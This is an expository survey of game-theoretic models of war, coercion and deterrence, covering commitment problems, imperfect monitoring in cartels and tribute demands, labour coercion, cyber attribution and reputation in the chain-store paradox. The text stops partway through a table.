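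Sawada and colleagues propose that a defender should choose a rule for signalling before it learns how resolute it will be. A law or an automated system could then carry out the rule, while the defender remains free to decide whether to fight. The signal no longer has to be expensive, because the rule determines what it means. If most defenders are likely to be resolute, then under the cheapest rule the resolute ones do nothing and the irresolute ones spend a little. The rule makes signalling cheaper but does not make war less likely than ordinary spending does. It also depends on the defender sticking to it, and Sawada and colleagues leave open what happens if the defender can change the plan later or override the system.

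### Learning by fighting

War can reveal what the two sides were hiding. In Baliga and Sjöström's example, only a tough North attacks, so an attack proves that North is tough, and the two sides should then be able to settle. But if South gave in as soon as fighting started, a weak North would have reason to start a short war too. Powell objects that private information often explains long wars poorly, since the two sides should learn about each other and come to terms.

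*Armed Conflict Bargaining*, a draft paper by Fearon and Jin (2021), shows that the answer depends on what information is private. In the paper's model, a government makes offers to a rebel group that may be weak or strong. Each time the group refuses, they fight for a while, and one side may win outright. In one example, weak and strong groups differ only in how much fighting harms them. The government makes an offer every month, and a war with no settlement would last a year on average. War breaks out 58 per cent of the time but lasts less than two months on average and never more than three. With daily offers, war is almost as likely but lasts at most three days.

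The government would like to keep its offers low for longer, so that weak groups accept less than strong ones. It can't, because once a group has refused, the government expects to gain by improving its offer quickly. Weak groups know this and wait. Economists call this result the Coase conjecture, and it suggests that hidden costs do little damage when agents can bargain quickly. But this holds only if the harm comes gradually, because a kidnapper who has killed the hostage can't make a better offer the next day.

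Baliga and Sjöström point out that the Coase conjecture also requires that only one side has private information. If both do, the result is typically a war of attrition, in which each side keeps fighting to prove that it deserves a bigger concession.

Hidden military strength can make wars much longer, even when only one side's strength is hidden. Suppose a strong group has a 51 per cent chance of winning a war that ends in outright victory, and a weak group has a 49 per cent chance. With monthly offers, this small difference more than doubles the average length of the war, to 4.4 months, and triples the maximum, to nine months. In another example, the government can never defeat a strong group, while a weak one would hold out for three years on average. Wars then last 3.4 years on average and can last more than eight, and even weekly offers hardly shorten them. The precise figures depend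 on costs and probabilities that Fearon and Jin chose for illustration.

A group's hidden strength slows bargaining because it affects what war is worth to both sides. A government would concede a great deal to a strong group, because its prospects in a war would be poor, but much less to a weak group that it expects to beat. If a group accepts a fairly generous offer that a strong one would have refused, the government learns that the group is weak and the offer was too high. The government therefore raises its offers slowly, and weak groups mostly refuse them in the hope of being taken for strong ones.

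These examples assume that the government honours any offer the group accepts. If it can go back to war instead, a weak group that accepts a generous offer reveals its weakness and loses the deal. Weak groups therefore stop accepting, and the government stops making serious offers. Fighting then separates the strong groups from the weak, because weak groups are more likely to collapse, and the longer a group survives, the more likely it is to be strong. Eventually the government offers terms that a strong group will accept. Fearon and Jin think this fits the history of many wars, in which both sides fight for years over incompatible aims that hardly change and then suddenly begin to negotiate. They attribute the long delay partly to hidden strength and partly to the fear that any concession will lead the other side to demand more.

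## Commitment problems: why agents fight when nothing is hidden

A government may refuse rebels a concession because it fears further demands, even if it knows exactly how strong they are. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to fighting fails because one side would later gain by breaking it. Better information doesn't help, since neither side is misinformed.

Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100 today and another 100 tomorrow. If they fight on either day, each side loses 20 and the winner takes everything from then on. A would win with probability 0.7 today but only 0.3 tomorrow. Each day B makes a final offer, and A accepts it or fights.

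If A fights today, it can expect 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120, and B can expect 0.3 × 200 − 20 = 40. If A holds off, B can give it at most 100 today. Tomorrow fighting will be worth only 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10 to A, so B will offer 10 and A will take it. A attacks because peace gives it at most 110, less than the 120 it expects from fighting today.

A split of 120 to 80 would have given A as much as fighting and B twice as much. For that, B would have to give A all 100 today and 20 tomorrow. But tomorrow 10 will be enough to keep A from fighting, and both sides know that B will then keep the rest. They fight, and lose 40 between them, because B can't commit to giving A the other 10.

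### Fear of a worse peace

In a preventive war, a declining side attacks a rising one. Fearon argues that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, whereas the usual explanation is that it expects the rival to attack later. In the example, B would never attack A tomorrow; it would only pay less. Fearon applies this argument to the 1991 Gulf War. Even if Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, he argues, it would not have invaded the United States, but its control of so much oil would have given it great bargaining power.

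The historian A.J.P. Taylor thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914, for instance, Russia might have wanted to promise not to press Austria too hard in the Balkans. Fearon thinks such a promise was not worth proposing, because Austria would have had to put up with a more aggressive policy once Russia was stronger. He doubts that this problem alone caused the war, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

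B could prevent the war in the example by giving up some of its future strength. If A's chance of winning tomorrow were still 0.4, A could expect 20 tomorrow and 120 in all, so it would have no reason to attack. B would end up with 80 instead of 40. Fearon suggests that European powers sometimes followed this logic when a state that gained territory let its rivals make gains too.

A could also prevent the war by binding itself to fight tomorrow unless B paid 20. B would pay, because fighting would then be worth only 50 to it, while paying would leave it 80. But the threat isn't credible, because if B offered 11, A would do better to accept than to fight for an expected 10. The war happens today partly because A can't make a credible threat about tomorrow.

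### First strikes and strategic ground

Fearon illustrates a second commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other to keep the peace. Meeting repeatedly doesn't solve this, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate.

Two sides may be in the same position if striking first greatly improves the odds. Suppose that in the earlier dispute over $100, where fighting costs each side $20, whoever attacks first wins three times out of four. A surprise attack is then worth $55 to either side. An even split gives each side $50, which is more than the $30 each can expect if they attack together, but either could gain $5 by attacking first. No split is safe, because each side would need at least $55, or $110 in total. In general, a safe split exists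 only if the difference between a side's chances of winning when it strikes first and when it strikes second is no larger than the two sides' combined costs as a share of the prize.

Fearon knows of no war that clearly began this way. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value of striking first, they did not argue that one side would attack no matter what the diplomats agreed. They had, after all, lived in peace with the same weapons before the crisis. He thinks first-strike advantages are more likely to make other problems worse. If attacking first raised the chance of winning only to 65 per cent, the safe splits in the example would run from $45 to $55, instead of $30 to $70. A small misjudgement of the other side would then be enough to cause a war.

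A third problem arises when the thing in dispute is a source of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Both sides wanted to avoid that war, and Fearon thinks Stalin's inability to commit to restraint may have helped cause it.

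Such concessions do not always lead to war. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which one side keeps demanding territory and each gain makes it stronger. If small gains change the odds of winning only slightly, the other side never fights. It loses its land gradually, because each demand is just small enough for it to accept. War occurs only if a small gain changes the odds sharply, as the capture of a mountain pass might.

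### Large, rapid shifts in power

Powell argues that all three problems are caused by a shift in power. A side that doesn't strike first gives its opponent the chance to, which shifts power towards the opponent just as the opponent's economic growth or the loss of a pass would. The side that is strong now can secure a certain amount by fighting. Its opponent must promise at least that much to prevent a war, but will not honour a promise that leaves it with less than it could later win by force.

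War is therefore unavoidable when the amount one side could secure by fighting rises from one period to the next by more than the fighting would destroy. The example of A and B doesn't meet this condition. War is worth 40 to B today and 50 tomorrow, a rise of only 10, while a war today destroys 40. A attacked only because B would make tomorrow's offer. If A made that offer instead, it could ask for 50, and peace would bring A as much as 150.

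If we raise A's chance of winning today to 0.9, war today is worth 160 to A and nothing to B. The value of war to B therefore rises from nothing today to 50 tomorrow. Even if B hands over everything today and A gets the best possible deal tomorrow, A receives only 150 from peace, so it attacks no matter who makes the offers.

For very patient agents dividing a long stream of benefits, Powell's formulas give the same threshold in all three cases. If war destroys a fraction d of the benefits, the shift in the chance of victory must exceed d/(1 − d), which is 25 percentage points when war destroys a fifth. The shift may be growth in the rising side's chances, the gap between striking first and striking second, or the jump that follows from giving up a pass. In the last case, the threshold applies if the side giving up territory sets the terms. If the side demanding it does, any jump can be enough.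 A rise of 50 points spread evenly over ten periods would not meet the 25-point threshold, because the chance of victory shifts by only 5 points each period.

Powell also counts disputes over indivisible stakes as commitment problems, which leaves hidden information and the inability to make binding promises as his two broad explanations of war between rational states.

Commitment problems can also cause war when power shifts within one opponent rather than between the two. A ruling faction that expects victory to keep it in office may reject a settlement that would make the whole country richer. Its domestic rivals would also gain from peace, but they can't credibly promise to look after the faction if it loses power.

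Deterrence may also cost too much. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. He wondered whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment. In Powell's model, if two very patient states spend a larger fraction of their resources on deterring each other than a war would destroy, at least one of them prefers war. For example, if they spend 30 per cent of their combined resources on weapons every year and a war would permanently destroy 20 per cent, one of them will attack. Both would gain by disarming together, but neither could trust the other to stay disarmed.

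### How fighting can end the problem

If two sides go to war because they cannot make binding promises, the same problem should stop them from ending the war by agreement. Total military victory would solve the problem, but Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, count 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, of which 67 ended without it. They argue that a theory of commitment problems is incomplete unless it explains what fighting changes to make agreement possible.

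They answer that fighting destroys what makes a surprise attack worthwhile. In their model, two sides can divide everything they own plus a disputed prize. Each side then decides whether to fight, without seeing the other's choice. Both sides lose something in a battle, and one of them may collapse, leaving the other with all that remains. A side that attacks while its opponent holds back can't collapse in that battle.

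In one example, each side starts with 30, the prize is worth 12, and each battle costs each side 1 and has an 18 per cent chance of making one side collapse. An even split at the start would give each side 36. By the paper's figures, a surprise attack after that split would be worth about 37.3, so neither side can trust the other, and they fight. If neither side has collapsed after 12 battles, only 48 is left, including the prize. An attack is now worth slightly less than an even split, which would give each side 24, so they make peace. By then they have destroyed twice the value of the prize, and each has less than the 30 it would have kept by giving the prize away at the start.

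The two sides could make peace after five battles if each could credibly threaten to answer a surprise attack by fighting to the finish. Neither threat is credible, because each side knows that the other would rather settle at the next opportunity. Since a surprise attack would risk only a short war, neither side can trust the other to keep the peace, and they fight seven more battles.

This example shows how destruction can make a settlement possible, but not why settlements are so common. With an 18 per cent chance of collapse in every battle, both sides survive 12 battles only about 9 per cent of the time, though other assumptions would give other frequencies. Like the Coase conjecture, the answer depends on harm that comes in stages.

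### When the threatener cannot promise to stop

Coercion can fail because the threatener can't commit to making only one demand. Suppose that a target would lose 100 if the threat were carried out and 30 if it made a concession. It would yield to a single demand. But if yielding will lead to five such demands in all, the target would lose 150 by meeting them all and 130 by conceding once and refusing later. It therefore refuses the first demand, and a threatener whose threat was credible inflicts the harm, even though both would have preferred a single concession.

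The target may refuse even if it isn't sure the threatener will return. If the threatener returns after each payment with probability r, a target that always gives in pays 30/(1 − r) on average, which exceeds 100 once r is above 0.7.

Schelling thought that the assurance that must accompany a threat is harder to give when the threat is meant to make someone act than when it is meant to deter. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, quote his example of a demand to move back a mile. The target has to believe that the threatener will not shoot if the target obeys, and will not then demand a second mile. Schelling thought that a long record of keeping such promises might be the only way to show this in advance. A deterrer has an easier task, because it already shows what will happen if the target complies by leaving the target alone. Sechser's *Militarized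 Compellent Threats* reports a related argument by the political scientist Barry Posen that deterrence is easier because giving in to a demand for action invites further demands, while obeying a deterrent threat does not.

Cebul and colleagues argue that power makes a state's threats more believable and its assurances less so, since a strong state can more easily come back for more. Suppose a threatener demands 30, can inflict a harm of 100, and would return with the same demand after each payment with probability 0.6. A target that yields would pay 75 on average, so it gives in. A stronger threatener makes the same demand and can inflict 150, but would return with probability 0.85. Yielding would now mean paying 200 on average, so the target refuses even though the threatened harm is larger.

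Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, similarly explains why strong states so often fail when they threaten much weaker ones. A weak state that gives in may gain a reputation for giving in. In his model, a challenger that understands how much this would harm the target can compensate with a side payment or a smaller demand, and the target then yields. But he argues that powerful states tend to underestimate the harm and so offer too little. His explanation therefore requires hidden information as well as fear of later demands. Cebul and colleagues think a target may refuse simply because it expects further demands whatever it does and so would gain nothing by yielding.

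A smaller demand may not help when the target expects the same threatener to return. In the example, five demands of 19 would cost the target 95, less than the harm. But after four payments the target would still pay up to 100 to avoid the harm, so the threatener would gain by raising the fifth demand. For the smaller demand to work, the threatener would have to promise to limit both the size and the number of its demands.

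The threatener may also be unable to promise that yielding will bring any relief. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the concluding chapter of a book on coercion, gives several examples. South Africa refused to sign the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s and 1980s because its leaders expected sanctions over apartheid to continue anyway. When Japan made concessions over the American oil embargo in 1941, the United States responded with new conditions, including ten further demands in late November. Japan's leaders concluded that the embargo would never end and went to war, though the chapter does not claim that this fully explains their decision. When the WannaCry ransomware attack hit 230,000 computers in 2017, victims had little reason to think that paying would recover their files, and after a week only about 300 had paid.

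There is some direct evidence that assurances matter. Sechser (2018), in *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, examined more than 200 coercive threats and found that states gave in more readily when they did not expect further challenges. Cebul and colleagues asked 1,028 Americans to advise their government in an imaginary crisis in which China demanded sovereignty over disputed islands. Respondents were about 13 per cent less willing to resist if they had read that China had kept an earlier agreement with Vietnam. When the scenario gave China military superiority, they trusted its assurances less, but their belief in its threats rose about twice as much, so on balance they became more willing to give in. Greater military power therefore need not make coercion less effective, at least among members of the public judging a hypothetical case.

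Even when a state expects further demands, refusing is not always the better choice. Treisman (2004) points out that fighting one challenger uses up resources that a state may need to deter others. A state with many potential enemies may therefore do better to appease one of them. If even resolute states do this, observers have no reason to take appeasement as a sign of weakness.

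## Punishment that must be inflicted because compliance cannot be seen clearly

A threatener can see whether a state has given up territory or a family has paid a ransom, but many threats concern conduct that is harder to observe. A government that warns its neighbour not to arm rebels, for example, may have only a few captured rifles from which to judge whether the neighbour obeyed. Game theorists call this imperfect monitoring, meaning that the deterrer sees only a noisy sign of what the target did. A compliant target will therefore sometimes look guilty. If the deterrer always excused targets that looked guilty, those that were guilty would escape too, and the threat would deter nobody. To deter effectively, it may have to carry out the threat sometimes, even against a target that complied.

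### The cost of a noisy sign

Suppose that a target can gain g in each period by secretly defying a threat. A bad sign appears with probability e if it complies and with a higher probability f if it defies. After a bad sign, the deterrer inflicts a harm H with probability r. A compliant target then loses erH on average, while a defiant one gains g and loses frH. The target complies if

(f − e)rH ≥ g,

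so the deterrer must punish bad signs with a probability of at least

r = g/[(f − e)H].

The target now complies in every period, but bad signs still appear. Its expected harm in each period is

erH = eg/(f − e).

The size of the punishment has dropped out. If e = 0.1, f = 0.5 and g = 20, the expected harm is 5. A deterrer that can inflict 100 must punish half of all bad signs, which means 5 per cent of periods. One that can inflict 1,000 needs to punish only one bad sign in twenty, or 0.5 per cent of periods, but each punishment is ten times worse. (Severity has other effects that this calculation leaves out.)

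Better observation reduces the expected harm. If a compliant target looked guilty only 1 per cent of the time, the expected harm would fall from 5 to about 0.4. If instead defiance produced a bad sign 90 per cent of the time rather than 50, the expected harm would fall from 5 to 2.5.

Severity can indirectly reduce the harm inflicted when some bad signs are stronger evidence of defiance than others, because a deterrer with a harsher punishment can reserve it for the stronger evidence. Suppose that 1 per cent of compliant periods and 20 per cent of defiant ones produce a glaring sign, and that 9 per cent and 30 per cent produce a faint one. The totals are the same as before. A deterrer that can inflict 1,000 can ignore the faint signs and punish about one glaring sign in ten, which lowers the expected harm in a compliant period to 1.05. One that can inflict only 60 has to punish every glaring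 sign and about two-thirds of the faint ones, and the expected harm is 4.3.

### Price wars among obedient firms

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied this problem in cartels. The members agree to limit production to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not the others' sales, and the price may fall because a firm cheated or because demand was weak. In the model, the firms keep to the agreement until the price drops below a certain level, then all produce more for a fixed time before returning to it.

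In equilibrium no firm cheats, so every firm knows that weak demand caused the low price. They fight a price war anyway, because without price wars each would have reason to cheat. No firm can gain by staying out of the war alone, since its best reply to rivals who have raised their output is to produce more too.

Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, found that the most profitable scheme of this kind in which all firms behave alike needs only two levels of output and a division of prices into two sets. After each period, the firms either restart the best arrangement available to them or begin the worst, depending on which set the price falls in. In *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (1990), the same economists extended this "bang-bang" property to a wider class of repeated games. Pearce (1992),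 quoted in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), explains that a milder punishment has to follow a wider range of signals, which distinguishes good behaviour from bad less reliably. The deterrer that could inflict only 60 had the same difficulty.

Firms that can pay each other may not need price wars. In *Efficient budget balancing cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, Demougin and Fishman model such a cartel whose members sell different products and can make side payments. They show that, under a technical assumption, some system of payments achieves the efficient outcome. A fine moves money from one firm to another, so the firms lose nothing overall. In the simplest case above, a compliant target would still pay 5 per period on average, but the deterrer would gain the same amount. This gain gives the deterrer a reason to invent bad signs, so fines work best when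 both sides can see the evidence. The target must also be able to pay.

### Demands that grow until they end in war

*A dynamic theory of war and peace* (Yared, 2010) examines what happens when a target sometimes can't concede. In each period, an aggressive country chooses whether to attack. War benefits it but hurts the target by more. If it holds back, the target can make a concession of any size up to some maximum. In some periods conceding would be prohibitively damaging, perhaps because of opposition at home, but only the target knows when this is so. When the aggressive country receives nothing, it can't tell whether the target was unable or unwilling to concede.

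If the two countries met only once, the aggressive one would attack, because a target that had escaped attack would have no reason to concede anything. Over many periods, the aggressive country can offer peace in return for concessions. But a target that is able to make a concession may pretend that it isn't. It will concede only if failing to do so makes its future worse. The aggressive country can't tell whether the target is pretending, so it has to punish the target even when the target really couldn't concede.

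Yared concentrates on efficient equilibria, in which neither country could do better unless the other did worse. In these equilibria, the aggressive country responds to a first missed payment by demanding more rather than going to war, because a larger concession hurts only the target, while war destroys something both countries value. When concessions can be very large, the next demand is the usual one plus the missed one with interest. Once the target pays, the demand returns to its usual level. However, the target may miss many payments in a row because it is unable to pay, and eventually the demand becomes so large that the target would pay it only to avoid war. Yared proves that in every equilibrium of the game, including the inefficient ones, any period of peace carries some probability of a later war.

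For example, suppose each period of war gives the aggressive country a payoff of 10 and the target a loss of 30. The target can pay in four periods out of five, and both countries value a payoff in the next period at 90 per cent of the same payoff today. Yared's formulas imply that the best equilibrium for the aggressive country starts with a demand for 153. If the target misses that payment, the demand rises to 180. If it misses again, the aggressive country attacks and the war never ends. This happens in 4 per cent of cases even though the target pays whenever it can.

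If the target makes either payment, the demand drops to 10. It then rises to 21, 33 and 47 with successive misses, and war breaks out only after at least ten misses in a row. The probability that any ten payments in a row will fail is about one in ten million, so the two countries together can expect destruction of only about 6.5 in present value, compared with 200 if they fought from the start.

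The first war can be temporary. When only war can punish another missed payment, the aggressive country can either take a small risk of permanent war or make a temporary war likely and offer the target another chance afterwards. The two punishments can hurt the target equally and be equally efficient, because a missed payment gives no clue about its cause. If the aggressive country had detailed evidence about whether the target could have paid, it would do best to reserve permanent war for the most damning evidence, as in the cartel models.

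Temporary wars can recur indefinitely if the target loses more than x̄/β in each period of war, where x̄ is the largest concession it can make and β is the weight that the countries give to the next period. Otherwise, every efficient equilibrium ends in permanent war. With the example's β of 0.9 and a loss of 30 per period, temporary wars can recur indefinitely if the largest concession is below 27.

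A greater ability to pay can therefore make permanent war inevitable. Yet the countries are better off at the start, because larger demands allow them to postpone war for longer. If new governments came to power that forgot what had happened before, they would avoid permanent war, but the target would have less reason to pay. (Yared notes that "permanent" war can also stand for a war that ends only for outside reasons.)

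Yared's historical example is the tribute that the Barbary States of North Africa demanded for the safe passage of American ships. The United States missed several payments, partly because its budget was small and Congress resisted. The ruler of Tripoli demanded more and more, and war broke out in 1801. The war ended in 1805 with some of the American debt forgiven, but the United States missed payments again and a second war followed in 1815. The first war fits the model well. The second fits less well because the model assumes that the balance of power never changes, and the United States won that war and stopped paying tribute.

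### Why pain falls on those with nowhere else to go

Unlike the aggressive country's target, some targets can leave, and the harm they suffer depends on their alternatives. Chwe (1990), in *Why Were Workers Whipped?*, used a model of an employer and a worker to argue that threatening pain can be rational, and that the people who suffer it are those with bad alternatives.

The earlier numbers can show why. Suppose that working hard costs a worker 20. Output is poor 10 per cent of the time if he works hard and 50 per cent of the time if he doesn't. The employer sees only the output. To make hard work worthwhile, good output has to leave the worker 50 better off than poor output, because 0.4 × 50 = 20. The employer can create this difference with a bonus for good output, pain after poor output, or some of each. Pain costs the employer nothing to inflict, but the worker will leave if his alternative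 is better. The cheapest terms he will accept are these:

| Value of the worker's alternative | Bonus for good output | Pain after poor output | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 22.5 |
| −25 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

The worker works hard in all three cases. In the last two, he still suffers pain one period in ten, when his luck is bad. Chwe offers his model to explain why employers during the industrial revolution beat child workers but not adults.

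Chwe takes the worker's alternatives as given. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, let the employer make them worse, for example by hiring guards or confiscating identity documents. In the middle row of the table, an employer who lowers the value of leaving by 10 can cut the bonus by 10 and increase the pain by 10. He saves 9 in average pay, while the worker loses 10. The difference of 1 is extra pain that benefits nobody, and the employer also has to pay the guards.

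Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that such coercion always increases effort and always reduces the total welfare of employer and worker. They also find that workers with worse alternatives suffer more coercion. An employer who wants a lot of effort has to reward good output often, so he saves more by making it harder to leave. More productive employers therefore use more coercion, and their workers are worse off, whereas workers in a free labour market are usually better off with a more productive employer.

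In unpublished work, the economist Naidu found that slaves on one American plantation who received more whippings picked more cotton. This is only a correlation, and slave owners also had motives for abuse besides profit. Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, argued that the case for using pain rather than ordinary rewards depends on whether the work mainly requires effort or care. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite him for the view that coercion is rare in work that requires care.

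### When the deterrer does not know whom to punish

An employer knows whose output was poor, but the victim of a cyberattack may not know who attacked it, or whether anyone did. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of mistake. A defender may miss an attack, as Iran did when it blamed faulty parts and incompetence for the damage that the Stuxnet worm was doing to its centrifuges. It may raise a false alarm, as the Democratic National Committee did in 2018 when it reported an apparent Russian attempt to break into its voter database. The intruders were hackers whom the party's Michigan branch had hired to test it. Or it may blame the wrong attacker. In 1998 three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel carried out a series of intrusions that American investigators attributed to Iraq. The investigators sent a strike team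 to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from.

In the model, several potential attackers face one defender, which gains by retaliating against the guilty but loses by retaliating against the innocent, so it retaliates only when it is sure enough of a suspect's guilt. Each attacker therefore looks less suspicious when the others attack more. Suppose the defender retaliates when it is at least 40 per cent sure, and an attack is equally likely to have come from either of two countries. Each is 50 per cent likely to be guilty, so the defender retaliates against both. If one country starts attacking twice as often as the other, the probability that the other is guilty falls to about 33 per cent. The defender now spares the less active country, which therefore has more reason to attack. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence exploited this kind of suspicion when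 it used North Korean internet addresses to attack the 2018 Winter Olympics.

Retaliation makes sense to this defender only because some alarms signal real attacks. If nobody ever attacked, every alarm would be false and the defender would ignore it, so attackers could strike without fear of retaliation. In this model, deterrence therefore cannot stop all attacks as long as some attackers would gain by striking unpunished.

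Better observation can weaken deterrence when the defender cannot commit in advance. Suppose that the chance of an attack is 50 per cent, and that the defender wants to be 60 per cent sure before it retaliates. Suspicious traces appear after 80 per cent of attacks and in 40 per cent of cases without one. When a trace appears, the chance that there was an attack is about 67 per cent, so the defender always retaliates. Attacking therefore raises an attacker's risk of retaliation by 40 percentage points, from 40 to 80 per cent.

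Suppose forensics improve, so that 30 per cent of attacks leave proof and only 50 per cent leave ambiguous traces. The probability of guilt after an ambiguous trace is then about 56 per cent, which is too low to justify retaliation, so the defender retaliates only when it has proof. Innocent suspects are safe, but attacking raises the risk of retaliation by only 30 percentage points, so more potential attackers will attack. In a 2018 draft of the paper, Baliga and colleagues explain that clearer evidence after some attacks can make the defender hold back after others, so that total retaliation falls.

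Reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, as does unambiguously attributing attacks that the defender would previously have missed. Committing to a policy in advance also helps. However, Baliga and colleagues show that the best policy may commit the defender to retaliate less after especially ambiguous evidence than it otherwise would.

### Whether the two sides would call the punishment off

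Baliga and colleagues' defender retaliates because the suspect may be guilty, but when a price war is due in Green and Porter's cartel, all the firms know that nobody cheated and all would gain by cancelling it. In the simplest case, the deterrer also knows that the target complied. If punishing leaves the deterrer any worse off, both sides would gain by agreeing to ignore the bad sign and carry on as before.

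Economists call this renegotiation, and it can destroy the threat, because a target that expects forgiveness after every bad sign has no reason to comply. In Yared's model, the target then never pays, so the aggressive country does better to fight. The result is permanent war, which is worse than the occasional war that the countries were trying to avoid. By one common test, an agreement would survive renegotiation only if it never puts both sides in a position that they like less than another position it could put them in. Yared's efficient equilibria all fail this test, and permanent war is the only equilibrium that passes.

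Punishments that benefit the deterrer are less likely to be renegotiated. An aggressive country would gladly cancel a war, but not a larger demand. A deterrer may also insist on a punishment even if it suffers too, because other potential opponents are watching.

Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, tested the theory with American students playing the part of firms. Pairs of students chose prices in two stages. If both chose high prices in both stages, each earned 180 in total. A student who undercut a partner in the first stage could earn 54 more. The partner could punish the cheat by choosing a low price in the second stage, which reduced the cheat's total to 144 but cost the partner just as much as the cheat. The theory predicted that if the two could talk between the stages, they would agree to forgo the punishment. The cheat would then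 earn 234, more than the 180 from cooperating, so allowing such talks would end cooperation.

Chats between the stages had the opposite effect. Among students who could chat only before the first stage, cooperation fell and then recovered, and 72 per cent chose the high price in the last round. Among those who could also chat between the stages, cooperation was more common and never declined. As the theory predicted, students often tried to talk their partners out of punishing them, and the financial punishments were weaker than in any other group that could communicate. But victims also used the chat to rebuke cheats, and Cooper and Kühn believe the rebukes were sufficient punishment.

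Highly rational agents might not care about a scolding. Cheating was also easy to see in this experiment, so the people who were scolded deserved it. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) compared games in which people saw each other's past actions clearly with games in which they saw only noisy signs of them. People managed to cooperate in both, but they were more lenient when the signs were noisy. Leniency spares people who complied but were unlucky enough to produce a bad sign. But in the simplest case, if a deterrer punishes bad signs with a probability below g/[(f − e)H], the target does better by defying.

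## Reputation: carrying out one threat so that later ones are believed

An agent that doesn't carry out a threat against one opponent may later face others who saw it back down. Carrying out the threat may make its later threats believable, which gives it a reason to inflict the harm regardless of what it gains from the current opponent. Generals, trade unions and monopolists have all reasoned this way. In 1978, however, Selten described a problem with this reasoning when all the agents are fully rational.

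### The chain-store paradox

Selten imagined a chain store with branches in 20 towns. One town at a time, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, sets out the payoffs. A rival that stays out gets 1, and the chain gets 5 from that town. If the rival enters, the chain can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which leaves both with nothing. Sharing all 20 markets would bring the chain 40. If price wars against the first three rivals frightened off the other 17, it would get 85.

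But in the 20th town the chain has no later rival to deter, so it will share that market whatever it did before, and the 20th rival enters. A price war in the 19th town can't change this, so the chain shares there too, and the 19th rival enters. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Every rival enters, the chain never fights, and it earns 40 in total.

Few people expect the game to go as Selten's argument predicts. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, a lecture for economics students, asks what the 101st challenger should do if the first 100 all entered and the chain fought every one. By Selten's argument it should enter, although the argument's prediction has just failed 100 times. Rosenthal thought that challengers should never be certain what the chain will do. If the last challenger thinks a price war is possible, entering is worth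 less to it. The chain then has more to gain by fighting the challenger before, and the doubts can grow with each step backwards until the early challengers stay out. Rosenthal admitted that this depends on estimates the theory does not supply.

The difficulty disappears if the series has no known end. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1981) shows that an endless series has an equilibrium in which the chain would fight any entrant and nobody enters. But an endless series also has many other equilibria, including one in which everybody enters and the chain never fights, so the theory no longer predicts much.

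### How a small doubt keeps challengers out

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) keeps the known end of the game but makes the challengers slightly unsure what kind of deterrer they face. Almost all deterrers are ordinary and would rather give in to any one challenger than fight it. A few are committed fighters, which prefer to fight every time. Only the deterrer knows which kind it is. The challengers at first believe with a small probability p that it is a committed fighter, and each of them sees everything that happened earlier.

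A challenger that enters gets b, a number between 0 and 1, if the deterrer gives in, and b − 1, a loss, if the deterrer fights. It gets 0 by staying out, so it enters only if it thinks the chance of a fight is below b. An ordinary deterrer gets a, which is more than 1, when a challenger stays out. It gets 0 when it gives in and loses 1 when it fights.

In the last encounter only a committed fighter fights, so the challenger stays out if p is above b. Suppose p is below b and two encounters are left. An ordinary deterrer would like to fight the first challenger to appear committed. If ordinary deterrers always did so, the last challenger would learn nothing from a fight and would enter anyway. If they never did, the last challenger would take a fight as proof of commitment and stay out, so an ordinary deterrer would gain by fighting.

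In equilibrium an ordinary deterrer therefore fights some of the time, just often enough that the last challenger, having seen a fight, puts the chance of a committed fighter at exactly b. For this to be so, the overall chance of a fight in the second-last encounter must be p/b. The challenger there stays out if p/b is above b, or in other words if p is above b². Each additional encounter multiplies the threshold by b again, so a challenger with n encounters left, counting its own, stays out if

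p > bⁿ.

The deterrer is willing to randomise because the next challenger, now indifferent, stays out with probability 1/a. This gives the deterrer an average gain of 1, which exactly offsets the loss from fighting.

Suppose that b = 0.5, p = 0.001 and there are 100 challengers. The threshold with ten encounters left is about 0.00098, just below p, so the first 91 challengers stay out. If one of the first 90 entered by mistake, even an ordinary deterrer would certainly fight, because giving in would reveal that it was ordinary and every later challenger would enter. The 92nd challenger enters, and the deterrer fights with a probability of about 26 per cent. If the deterrer gives in, the remaining eight all enter and it never fights again. If it fights, the probability that it is a committed fighter rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 256, and the 93rd challenger is indifferent between entering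 and staying out.

Fights can therefore happen only in the last nine encounters, and in about three series out of four there are none at all. If a is 2, Kreps and Wilson's formulas give these averages for 100 challengers:

| Gain from unopposed entry (b) | Chance of a committed fighter (p) | Challengers certain to stay out | Average number of fights |
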